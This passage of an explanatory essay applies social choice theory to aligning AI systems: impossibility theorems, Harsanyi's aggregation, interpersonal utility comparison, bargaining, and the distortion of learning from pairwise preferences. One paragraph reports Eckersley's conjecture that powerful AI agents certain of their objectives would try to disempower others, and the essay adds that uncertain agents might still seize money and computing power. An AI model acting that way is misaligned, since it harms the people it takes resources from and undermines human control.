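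The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of possible populations has some such unwelcome consequence. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies these results to the objectives of AI systems. The simplest theorem he describes has four conditions, other things being equal:

- Quality: some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
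- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: take three welfare levels and a group at the highest. If we add a large enough group at the lowest level, an equal population of the same total size at the middle level is at least as good as the two groups together.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

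To see the conflict, let levels 1, 2 and 3 all count as very low.

1. Start with a population P, at level 100, that satisfies the quality condition.
2. Raise everyone in P to 101 and add a very large group at level 1. By dominance addition, the result is at least as good as P.
3. By inequality aversion, a population of the same total size in which everyone is at level 2 is at least as good again.
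4. By egalitarian dominance, the same number of people at level 3 is better still, so it is better than P.
5. By the quality condition, P is at least as good as the population at level 3, which contradicts step 4.

This cycle arises even though everyone's welfare is known and fully comparable. It doesn't come from disagreement between people, since a single person who accepts all four conditions contradicts herself.

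Few of a chatbot's answers affect who will exist. The theorem matters more for Eckersley's other examples, such as a system that allocates doctors' time and so trades off length of life, quality of life and fertility. He argues that learning the objective from human feedback does not help, because people who compare outcomes two at a time will express the same conflicting judgments. (Eckersley also attributes Arrow's theorem partly to a need for incentive compatibility, but none of Arrow's conditions is about honest reporting.)

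### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

One response is to accept whichever unwelcome conclusion seems least bad, as some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into a high-stakes system while people disagree so much about it. He proposes making these systems uncertain about their objectives, and describes two ways to do this.

In the first, the system has a partial ranking, so it can treat two outcomes as incomparable. Eckersley proves that it must treat at least two pairs in the cycle this way. If only P and the population at level 3 were incomparable, the other comparisons would still imply that P is worse.

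He admits that it is hard to know what the system should do when it can't compare its options. It could do nothing, ask a person, pick at random or look for a better option. But doing nothing has consequences when patients are waiting, and the person may hold the same conflicting views. A series of reasonable choices can also end badly. Suppose the system can't compare treatment plan X with plan Y, or Y with a version of X in which everyone waits slightly longer. It could switch from X to Y and then to the slower version of X, which it ranks below the original X. To avoid this, it would have to keep track of the options it has already given up.

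In the second version, the system assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Eckersley proves that if n conditions form a cycle, at least one of them must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. This is because every complete ranking violates at least one condition in the cycle, so the n probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and can't all be below 1/n. With the four conditions above, at least one has a 25% or higher chance of being violated. For the annotators' majority preferences, giving the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a probability of one third each meets the bound exactly.

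This version gives the system more information. Eckersley suggests that it could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This is sensible for a hospital because it reserves human attention for the cases where the ethical considerations are most evenly balanced. But someone has to set the margin, and a system that must act without supervision will still sometimes violate one of the conditions.

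Uncertainty is also not enough by itself. If a designer assigns numerical values to the outcomes under each possible ranking and has the system maximise expected value, the expected values form a single complete ranking, to which Arrhenius's theorem applies. Eckersley's proposal therefore helps more through its rule for deferring to people than through its probabilities.

Eckersley conjectures more broadly that powerful agents certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof or experiment for either conjecture. The second is more doubtful, because an agent unsure which of several goals to pursue may still find that more money and computing power would help with all of them, and it may have to take these from someone else.

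## How could one person's utility be compared with another's?

If everyone's utility is measured in the same unit, adding utilities meets all of Arrow's conditions as Sen restated them. Economists and philosophers have argued for almost a century over whether such a unit exists, and those who think it does have proposed very different ones.

### Robbins's doubt and everyday comparisons

Economists once argued that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility. According to Akarinohon's *Voting theory*, the economist Lionel Robbins replied that this claim goes beyond science, because nobody can measure changes in another person's utility. In 1938 Robbins retold the story of a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed, but he thought no observation could prove the man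 wrong.

Arrow shared this doubt. In an interview that Caradonna and Raines quote, he said he would like to be a utilitarian but didn't know where the utilities would come from: "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add."

The usual reply is that people compare each other's welfare every day. A parent with one free evening, for example, decides which child needs it more. The economist John Harsanyi accepted that people cannot fully compare mental states in practice, but thought that they can make some comparisons because they have similar backgrounds.

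This reply is convincing when the difference is large. If an assistant's hedging irritates one user and its bluntness leads another to take a dangerous dose, few people would call it meaningless to compare the two harms. But the reply doesn't give the developer an exact weight for each user's utility. Sen suggested in 1970 that a planner could work with a range of weights instead. Suppose one unit of Ann's utility is worth somewhere between a tenth of a unit and ten units of Bob's. A policy that takes 1 unit from Ann and gives Bob 50 is then an improvement at every weight in the range. If Bob gains only 5, the answer depends on the weight, so the planner can't rank the policy against leaving things as they are. This approach gives up the requirement that a social ordering rank every pair of alternatives.

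The economist David Pearce argues in *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) that economists took Robbins's kind of doubt too far. He says this led Arrow and most economists to an unnecessary interpretation of the impossibility theorem, and left them without an accepted language for utility information that choices don't reveal.

Harsanyi also tried to make everyday comparisons more precise. Mongin and Pivato (2018) trace the Impartial Observer Theorem to a few lines in his 1953 paper. An observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. To choose a policy, she needs extended preferences, which rank being Ann under policy A against being Bob under policy B. If she judges policies by their expected utility, she picks the one with the highest average utility. But another observer may rank the same lives differently.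 Someone then has to combine their rankings, which brings back Arrow's problem.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other theorem needs no imaginary observer. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a weighted sum of utilities from assumptions about choice under risk:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
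- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

Everyone must also agree on the probabilities. The group's utility W is then

$$W(x) = w_1 u_1(x) + \dots + w_n u_n(x) + \text{constant}$$

Ranking by expected utility requires a condition also called independence. In *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the condition is that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others doesn't change which of them is better. It is about gambles and differs from both Arrow's and Luce's independence conditions.

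The proof is short for two people. Suppose Lena and Omar have these utilities for four policies:

| Policy | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 0 |
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.5 |

1. Set the group's utility for O to 0, and call its utilities for P and Q w₁ and w₂.
2. A lottery with a 30% chance of P, a 50% chance of Q and a 20% chance of O has an expected utility of 0.3 for Lena and 0.5 for Omar, the same as R.
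3. Both are indifferent between R and the lottery, so by Pareto indifference the group is too.
4. The group ranks lotteries by expected utility, so its utility for R is 0.3w₁ + 0.5w₂.

The same method works for any other policy. If the group must also prefer whatever benefits one person and harms nobody, the weights are positive.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the weights can't vary with the situation. A developer who accepts the assumptions therefore can't give a panel of doctors more weight on medical questions than on religious ones.

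But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If w₁ is twice w₂, the group prefers P to Q, and if w₂ is twice w₁, it prefers Q. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, therefore add further conditions to fix the weights. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights are objective or rest on value judgments depends on how much factual information we have about the people.

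The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the group should rank lotteries by expected utility. Under that assumption, a group that is indifferent about which of two patients gets a kidney must also be indifferent between giving it to one of them outright and tossing a coin, though many people would think the coin toss fairer.

### Do choices between gambles measure welfare?

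Sen objected that a weighted sum of these utilities need not be a sum of people's welfare. The utilities come from choices between gambles, and those choices reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as how well off each outcome would make her.

Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and policy X gives Lena 81 and Omar 1, while policy Y gives each of them 36. X has the higher total, 82 compared with 72. But suppose Lena and Omar both dislike risk, so that the utility inferred from their choices between gambles is the square root of their well-being. With equal weights, the group's utility is 9 + 1 = 10 for X and 6 + 6 = 12 for Y, so Y ranks higher under Harsanyi's formula even though it produces less total well-being.

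Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen considered the aggregation theorem "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it shows how to write the group's preferences as a formula. John Weymark developed the objection further. He later conceded in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility that he and Sen had ignored, though he did not accept their defence of Harsanyi.

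Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, replied that the objection assumes "well-being" already refers to a precise quantity. If the word is too vague for that, nobody can say that expected utility measures the wrong thing, and Harsanyi has defended utilitarianism as fully as anyone could coherently ask.

Another way to measure strength of preference is to ask people directly whether the step from C to B matters more to them than the step from B to A. The mathematician Franz Alt built a theory of utility on such comparisons in 1936. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves that if versions of Harsanyi's theorem hold for both this kind of utility and the kind derived from choices between gambles, the two must coincide. Researchers could then estimate strength of preference from those choices, but the result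 may also mean that one of the assumptions is far too strong.

Greaves's reply rebuts the claim that Harsanyi measured the wrong quantity, but it helps a developer less, because two annotators who would be equally harmed by a response may still have different utilities if one is more willing to gamble. The developer has to decide whether that difference should affect the result.

### When people disagree about the facts

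If people disagree about probabilities, the weights in Harsanyi's theorem must change over time. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows this with an example in which Alice and Bob jointly own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

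A robot with equal, fixed weights splits the cake, so each person gets 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan in advance. Critch and Russell prove that a robot with fixed weights can't give them both an expected utility of 27.

They call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one person's expected utility without lowering another's, with each person using their own beliefs. Such a policy must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that their beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed:

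$$\text{weight of person } i \;\propto\; w_i \times P_i(\text{observations})$$

If the cake is red and the starting weights are equal, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. If everyone has the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

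The shift compounds. If ten independent events occur, each of which Alice had given a 60% chance and Bob a 40% chance, her weight becomes about 58 times his. Critch and Russell suggest that sharing control in this way could persuade two countries to build one powerful AI system together instead of racing each other. The method assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. It also does not determine the starting weights.

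It suits a contract between companies better than a system for the public. Alice and Bob both like the plan only because they disagree about the cake, so at least one of them is badly mistaken about what they will get. Over many years, people who predict events poorly would lose almost all their influence, although their welfare matters as much as anyone's. Peitler and Schlag cite a related result by Philippe Mongin from the 1990s, that a group with its own probabilities and utilities can't always respect its members' unanimous preferences when their beliefs differ. Some economists have responded by weakening the Pareto condition, which seems right for a public system.

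### Giving everyone the same range

Something has to fix the weights. The 0-to-1 method, which gives everyone's utilities the same range before adding them, is one way to do so:

$$W(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}$$

Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave a set of axioms for this rule in 1999 and called it relative utilitarianism. Here is an example with three annotators:

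| | Annotators 1 and 2, each | Annotator 3 | Total | Total after removing C and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

As in the earlier example of this method, withdrawing C changes the winner from B to A. A change of opinion about C can also put A above B, which violates Arrow's condition itself. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 come to prefer C to B and now value A, B and C at 1, 0.8 and 0.9. Rescaling turns these values into 1, 0 and 0.5. A still has 2 points and B drops to 0.5, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

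Peitler and Schlag separate these two effects. One version of their rule sets each person's range over the alternatives currently available, so a withdrawal can change the result, but opinions about unavailable alternatives can't. The other version sets the range over everything that could arise in the setting, so opinions about unavailable alternatives can change the result, but a withdrawal can't. They prove that each version is the only rule that meets its own set of conditions, if there are at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people. Both versions let a developer safely ignore any alternative that lies within everyone's existing range. In the table, removing B would leave A ahead of C by 2 to 1.

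An example from Pearce shows how much the choice of range matters. Five children face two policies. Under X, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under Y, the fifth child is cured and the other four get 1,000 toys each. If the range covers only X and Y, X wins 4 to 1. If it also covers possible policies under which each of the other children dies, Y wins. With death scored as 0, 1,001 toys as 1 and 1,000 toys as 0.999, X totals 4 and Y nearly 5.

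This is a strong argument for the wider range, but someone has to decide how wide it should be. A language model could in principle produce almost anything. If each annotator's scale runs down to the worst response imaginable, the differences between ordinary responses shrink to almost nothing, and small disagreements about how bad the worst response is could decide the result.

Adding a response that nobody wants can change the winner. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 prefer A to B and annotator 3 prefers B, so A wins by 2 to 1. The sampler then adds some gibberish, which everyone ranks last. If the rescaled utilities are now 1 for A and 0.8 for B for annotators 1 and 2, and 0.1 for A and 1 for B for annotator 3, B wins by 2.6 to 2.1. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow noticed this sensitivity in 1951. The measure the paper proposes sets the range after excluding any alternative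 that is worse for everyone than some other alternative, so the gibberish would have no effect.

Another option is to equalise variance, which the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended. The developer subtracts each person's average utility from each of their utilities and divides the results by that person's standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities are equally spread out. In the table's example, the totals become 0.63 for A, 0.93 for B and −1.55 for C. B wins again, and A would again win if C were removed.

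Equalising variances instead of ranges gives a single extreme alternative less influence. Suppose an annotator thinks one response in a hundred is terrible and values the rest between 0.9 and 1. If we equalise ranges, her preferences among those 99 count for about a tenth as much as those of someone whose utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If we equalise variances, they count for about three tenths as much. The drawback is that adding forty copies of a response changes everyone's variance, even though it leaves their ranges the same.

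### Utility monsters

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. A rule that adds utilities would give the monster everything. If a policy raises one user's utility by 1,000 and lowers that of 900 others by 1 each, total utility rises by 100, so the rule favours the policy. If everyone's utilities are first rescaled to the same range over the two outcomes, the policy loses by 900 to 1.

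A cap on each person's influence therefore stops the monster and limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating. But someone whose life depends on a response has a much larger stake than someone who dislikes its tone, and the cap removes that difference too. This happened to the fifth child when the range covered only X and Y. The developer can't use the size of the numbers to distinguish the Brahmin's suspect claim from the child's genuine illness, so he needs other evidence of what is at stake.

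### Money as a common unit

Money is one such outside measure. The developer estimates how much each person would pay to get one alternative rather than another and adds up the amounts. But what people can pay depends on their wealth. If a rich user would pay £50 to avoid a lecture and a poor user can afford only £5 for advice he badly needs, avoiding the lecture counts ten times as much as getting the advice.

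The result can also depend on which good serves as the unit. Peitler and Schlag prove this for consumer surplus, the standard measure of what buyers gain in a market. Suppose Mona values an hour of computing time at $3, Nils values it at 50 cents, and the developer can give either Mona one hour or Nils $2. Measured in dollars, Mona would gain 3 and Nils 2, so Mona gets the hour. Measured in hours, with the same preferences, Mona would gain 1 and Nils 4, so Nils gets the money.

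Economists sometimes defend adding up people's gains and losses in money on the grounds that the winners could compensate the losers. Peitler and Schlag describe a company that charges students $20 and adults $35 for the same product. If the law requires one price for everyone, the company charges $30. Adults then gain $18,750 in total and students lose $7,500, so total surplus rises. If adults paid students $10,000, both groups would be better off, but such payments rarely happen.

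If each buyer's utility is scaled from 0 for no purchase to 1 for buying at cost (a price of zero here), moving from separate prices to a single price lowers the average student's utility from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the average adult's from 0.25 to 0.33. Separate prices are therefore better on this measure if the groups are equally large. A single price is better only if students make up less than about 29% of buyers.

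### A shared unit that need not be money

Caradonna and Raines extend the idea of a common unit beyond money. In their theory, a unit is anything that a planner could add to a state of the world in measured amounts. Write φₜ(x) for state x with t units added. People's utilities are comparable if there is some unit that satisfies, for every person i,

$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t$$

Money fits this definition if an extra dollar always adds the same amount to everyone's utility. A unit could also be a percentage increase in everything people consume, or a shift in probability from bad outcomes to good ones.

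A shared unit can't exist if no possible change would make everyone better off, because adding a unit must benefit everyone. Suppose policies for an assistant differ only in bluntness and formality. If Ann always wants more of both and Ben always wants less of both, in the same proportions, their utilities are not comparable in this sense.

Caradonna and Raines's proof that a planner with a shared unit must add utilities assumes that his rule meets four conditions:

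- It uses only utility differences measured in the shared unit.
- It meets Arrow's independence condition, restated for utilities.
- It prefers any alternative that is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- It treats people alike.

Suppose alternative X gives two people utilities of 3 and 0, and alternative Y gives them 1 and 2. Only differences matter, so we can subtract 1 from the first person's utility for both alternatives. X now gives 2 and 0, and Y gives 0 and 2. A rule that treats people alike must rank these equally. Alternatives with equal totals therefore tie, and adding utility for either person breaks the tie in favour of the higher total.

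This way around Arrow's theorem keeps independence. It gives up purely ordinal information and, because some preferences have no shared unit, unrestricted domain.

The planner may still have several units to choose from. Suppose Vera and Will belong to a club that may receive a grant of $0, $50 or $100. Both rank gambles by expected utility. On a scale from 0 for $0 to 1 for $100, Vera values $50 at 0.8 and Will at 0.5.

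One possible unit is moving one percentage point of probability from $0 to $100. This raises each person's utility by 0.01, so their weights are equal, as in relative utilitarianism. Another is moving one percentage point from $0 to $50, which raises Vera's utility by 0.008 and Will's by 0.005. For these gains to count as equal, Will must have 1.6 times Vera's weight. If the club can choose between $50 for certain and a 63% chance of $100, the certain grant has the higher weighted total under equal weights, but the gamble does when Will has the larger weight.

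A third kind of unit is a fixed proportional increase in the chance of getting more than the worst prize. This increase multiplies each person's expected utility above the worst prize by the same factor, so it raises the logarithm of that utility by the same amount for everyone. Adding these logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities.

Caradonna and Raines prove that, for groups with sufficiently varied preferences over gambles, every shared unit is one of these types or a combination of them. This partly answers Sen's objection, because it gives a reason to use expected utilities or their logarithms instead of some other transformation. Under their theory, a planner can consistently measure everyone's utility in the same unit. But they don't claim that a unit corresponds to what anyone feels, and the theory doesn't settle whether a unit matters as much to one person as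 to another.

The choice of unit can reverse a policy recommendation. In one of their examples, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and the richest spends 80% of its money on the first of two goods. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. If the unit is a percentage increase in consumption, the total loss is 0.65 from taxing the first good and 0.88 from taxing the second, so the government should tax the first. Under a standard money measure, the losses are 1.55 and 1.31, so the government should tax the second. The money measure gives the richest household's losses three times the weight of losses to the household that mostly buys the second good.

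### Nash's product

Bargaining theory offers a way to avoid comparing people at all. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash considered people who can agree on an alternative or fall back on a disagreement outcome d, such as having no shared system. His solution maximises the product of everyone's gains:

$$\prod_i \big(u_i(x) - u_i(d)\big)$$

Like any product of utilities, the product of people's gains, u(x) − u(d), needs no common unit. It also needs no common zero, because adding a constant to someone's utilities changes u(x) and u(d) equally and leaves the gain the same.

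Nash's solution needs a disagreement outcome, d. The order of two alternatives can change if someone changes their mind about d, so the rule violates Arrow's independence condition unless d and everyone's opinion of it are fixed. Alternatives that leave someone worse off than d are excluded, which limits the domain. The solution does satisfy Nash's own condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the winning agreement still win if other agreements are withdrawn. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) studies a different solution, which measures each person's utility against her best possible outcome and then adds the results. That solution can violate Nash's condition, because withdrawing someone's best outcome changes her scale.

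*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two players get 4 and 1 if they both choose B, 2 and 2 if they both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. B has the higher sum of utilities, and S has the higher minimum. The product of utilities is 4 for both, but a coin toss between them gives expected utilities of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5. Nash's rule therefore ranks the coin toss above both outcomes. A group that ranks lotteries by expected utility could never rank a lottery above all of its possible outcomes, so the rule also violates Harsanyi's assumption about the group.

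The disagreement outcome also favours people who would do well without an agreement. If the first player would get 2 without one, the product is 2 for B and 0 for S, and no coin toss, even a weighted one, gives a higher product than B, so the player with the better fallback gets his favourite outcome. This is a poor standard of fairness for a public system, though it may predict how two companies would negotiate.

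Stastny and colleagues studied AI systems that negotiate for different owners. If one system maximises the sum of utilities and another maximises the lowest utility, each may insist on the outcome that is fair by its own standard, and both may end up with nothing. In their experiments, systems that could switch between such standards cooperated more often, but more flexible systems are also easier to exploit.

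### Shares of policy space

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids comparing people's utilities by turning each person's utilities into ranks. It studies systems that act repeatedly in different situations, where each person has a reward function. As Wei Dai said of utilities, a person's choices can't reveal the scale of her rewards, but doubling her rewards can change which policy has the highest total reward across people.

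One approach is to describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The possible policies form a geometric space, and a policy's score for a person is the share of that space taken up by policies the person likes less. Adding these scores across people gives a version of the Borda count that can handle infinitely many policies. Like the ordinary Borda count, it does not satisfy independence.

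Another of their methods adapts the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin proposed for elections. It lets any x% of people veto x% of the policies. A group blocks a policy if its members all prefer some set of policies to it and the group is large enough to veto every policy outside that set. The method produces a set of acceptable policies instead of a social ordering.

Suppose a policy specifies only how often an assistant is blunt. Two of three users want it to be blunt as often as possible, and the third wants it never to be blunt. The Borda version makes it always blunt. Under the veto version, the first two users can block any frequency below two thirds and the third can block any frequency above it, so the assistant is blunt two thirds of the time.

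These methods don't measure how much anyone cares, and the shares depend on how the designer describes the possible actions. If he lists two blunt wordings instead of one, policies that are blunt at least half the time grow from half of the space to three quarters. The veto version then makes the assistant blunt about 82% of the time, although the users' preferences haven't changed. Alamdari and colleagues' experiments favoured a third method, quantile fairness, which aims for a policy that each person likes at least as much as some guaranteed share of the space. In the example, it makes the assistant blunt half the time with one blunt wording and about 71% of the time with two.

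## Can developers collect the cardinal information they would need?

Developers who have settled on a common unit still have to find out how much each person gains from each response. The comparisons they normally collect don't contain this information. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response Y to Z by 0.1 units of utility, and 40% prefer Z to Y by 0.9. Z's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, even though Y wins the vote 60 to 40. If the two groups swap intensities, Y's average utility is higher by 0.50, but the vote is the same.

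### Why inconsistent choices don't reveal total utility

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose less consistently when they care less, so a developer who asked one annotator to choose between Y and Z many times could infer how strongly she prefers Y from how often she picks it. Pooling single answers from different people does not give the same information. Halpern and colleagues state the general result. Let F(t) be the probability that someone picks Y when she values it t units more than Z. The share of votes for Y is then the average of F(t) over the population. Unless F is a straight line, two populations can produce the same share but differ in total utility.

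For example, let F(t) = σ(5t), where σ is the logistic function. Someone with a gap of 0.1 picks her favourite 62% of the time, and someone with a gap of 1 picks it 99% of the time. The second gap is ten times as large, but it moves the vote only about four times as far from an even split. If 80% of people prefer Y by 0.1 and 20% prefer Z by 1, the vote splits almost evenly, although Z is ahead by 0.12 on average. A population in which everyone is indifferent also splits evenly. Adding annotators would only make the estimate of the split more precise.

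Measuring how much better one response is than another is also difficult with only one person. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two improvements: fixing an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. People would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry fit treats the improvements as equally large.

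### How much utility comparisons can lose

Distortion measures how badly a rule can do without cardinal information. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total utility to the total utility the rule achieves, so a distortion of 2 means that the rule may achieve only half of what was possible. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated it for a model in which each person assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and picks y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where η measures how sharply choices follow utilities.

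They proved that if each person answers only one question, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many responses. For large η this is about η/2. Maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats in expected majority margin, achieve exactly this figure. Standard reward learning without a penalty picks the Borda winner, which does worse. Its distortion is at most the square of the formula and, for large η, at least about η.

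| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Developers can learn less about the strength of people's preferences from their choices as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks her favourite would do so whether she preferred it slightly or strongly.

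The proof for maximal lotteries is short. Write s for σ(η) − ½ and W for average utility.

1. Because the logistic curve flattens out, any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1 satisfy

$$\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,u - s\,v$$

2. Let p be the maximal lottery and q the lottery with the highest average utility. Since p wins at least half of its comparisons with q, the left side is at least zero on average.

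3. So (η/4)W(p) is at least sW(q), and W(q)/W(p) is at most η/(4s), which equals the formula above.

No rule can do better, because in some populations the data don't identify the best response. For example, with η = 5 and 100 responses, suppose about 2.5% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. A's average utility is then two and a half times that of any other response. But every pair splits evenly, so the data would look the same if another response were in A's place, and a rule can only pick at random.

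If each person answers two or more questions, some rules could detect that a few people pick A every time. Maximal lotteries and the Borda count still can't, because neither selects a response that loses to every other response by majority, and a tiny change in the population makes A such a response.

A limit on how far training may move from the base model can make RLHF much worse. Suppose η = 10 and nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. If nearly all comparisons involve C, B beats C slightly more often than A does because of that small minority, so B gets a higher score than A. C is the best choice, but if the base model almost never gives C, the limit leaves only A and B. RLHF then picks B, although A's average utility is 500 times B's.

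This example requires a sampler that produces C over 20,000 times as often as A or B. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly RLHF can perform when the sampler matches the base model. Nash learning's bound holds in every case, because its opponent faces the same limit and the policy has to do well against the best response still available.

All these figures are worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and used held-out ratings to calculate welfare. For the group that did worst, the best fixed lottery over coffees was on average 1.28 times as good as the one from Nash learning. Their method, which gives different groups different lotteries, reduced this ratio to 1.08. The method's theoretical worst case within each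 group is no better than the formula, but the distortion approaches 1 when a group's members share a favourite.

### What the range from 0 to 1 assumes

Gölz and colleagues let people's utilities span different ranges, so one person's may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 0.01. This assumes less than the scales in earlier work on distortion, but it still requires a unit and a zero that mean the same for everyone. It also sets a maximum utility, which rules out utility monsters.

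The zero point matters because distortion is a ratio of utilities. In the example with 100 responses, adding 1 to every utility would change nobody's choices, but A would go from being 2.5 times as good as the others to being about 1.5% better. A developer therefore needs to know what a utility of zero stands for to interpret the claim that RLHF may lose most of the achievable utility.

The model also gives everyone the same η, so the estimated strength of a person's preference depends on how consistently that person chooses. It treats a user who always picks the blunter answer as caring a great deal about bluntness, and a patient who can't decide between two treatments as nearly indifferent, even if the wrong one could kill him.

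### Asking what an improvement is worth

A more direct approach is to ask people how much they care, as Whitfill and Slocum recommend. They prove that comparisons are not enough even when the developer has a single set of preferences, so their argument does not depend on disagreement between people.

Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 writes the better poem. Two developers could agree on both comparisons, but one could care more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their datasets would be identical, so any training algorithm would choose the same model for both developers, which would be the wrong choice for one of them. The theorem concerns trade-offs between prompts rather than between people, but in both cases the missing information is how strong the preferences are.

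To collect this information, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on responses from two existing datasets. Stating an amount reportedly took 6–10% longer than just choosing. The payments were hypothetical, and some labellers gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars.

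If w is the stated value of moving from response y to y′, the reward model minimises

$$\sum \big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

In their experiments, Whitfill and Slocum used a version of this loss that trains the language model directly. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

| Measure | DPO | Training on amounts |
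|---|---|---|
| Chose the model that labellers preferred overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Ranked the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the difference was mainly substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the difference was mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

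The first row is the strongest evidence. It comes from 401 trials with pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials. Training on amounts chose a model at least as good as the other model in 44 of these, and DPO did in 16. The amounts therefore carried useful information about which prompts mattered more.

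The other rows come from a full training run and are less convincing. Most of the accuracies are close to chance, and they vary a lot with the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the model trained on amounts ranked the preferred response higher 65% of the time and the DPO model 50%, but with a stronger penalty both did so only 34% of the time. In a separate simulation, training on amounts improved the average reward 50% more than DPO did, but it used the exact reward differences, with no human error.

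### Are the amounts comparable between people?

Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts before pooling them. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all of a person's rewards by a constant doesn't change her preferences. The theorem holds for one person, but dividing each labeller's amounts by a different constant changes how much each labeller counts relative to the others. Giving every labeller the same variance is a choice about fairness, which the data can't determine.

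Without the adjustment, the amounts would reflect the labellers' wealth. They would also be an imperfect measure of users' welfare because the labellers were judging answers to other people's questions. A labeller who offers $5 for better medical advice is guessing what the advice is worth to someone who is ill.

Each training example has only one labeller, so the dataset can't be used to measure how closely different people's dollar amounts agree. On a small separate set, labellers agreed about 67% of the time. For Whitfill and Slocum's purpose, this disagreement is noise around the developer's own preference. A developer who wants to add up different people's utilities would need several people's amounts for the same responses, and a reason to assume that a dollar represents the same utility for each person.

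### Questions that reveal more

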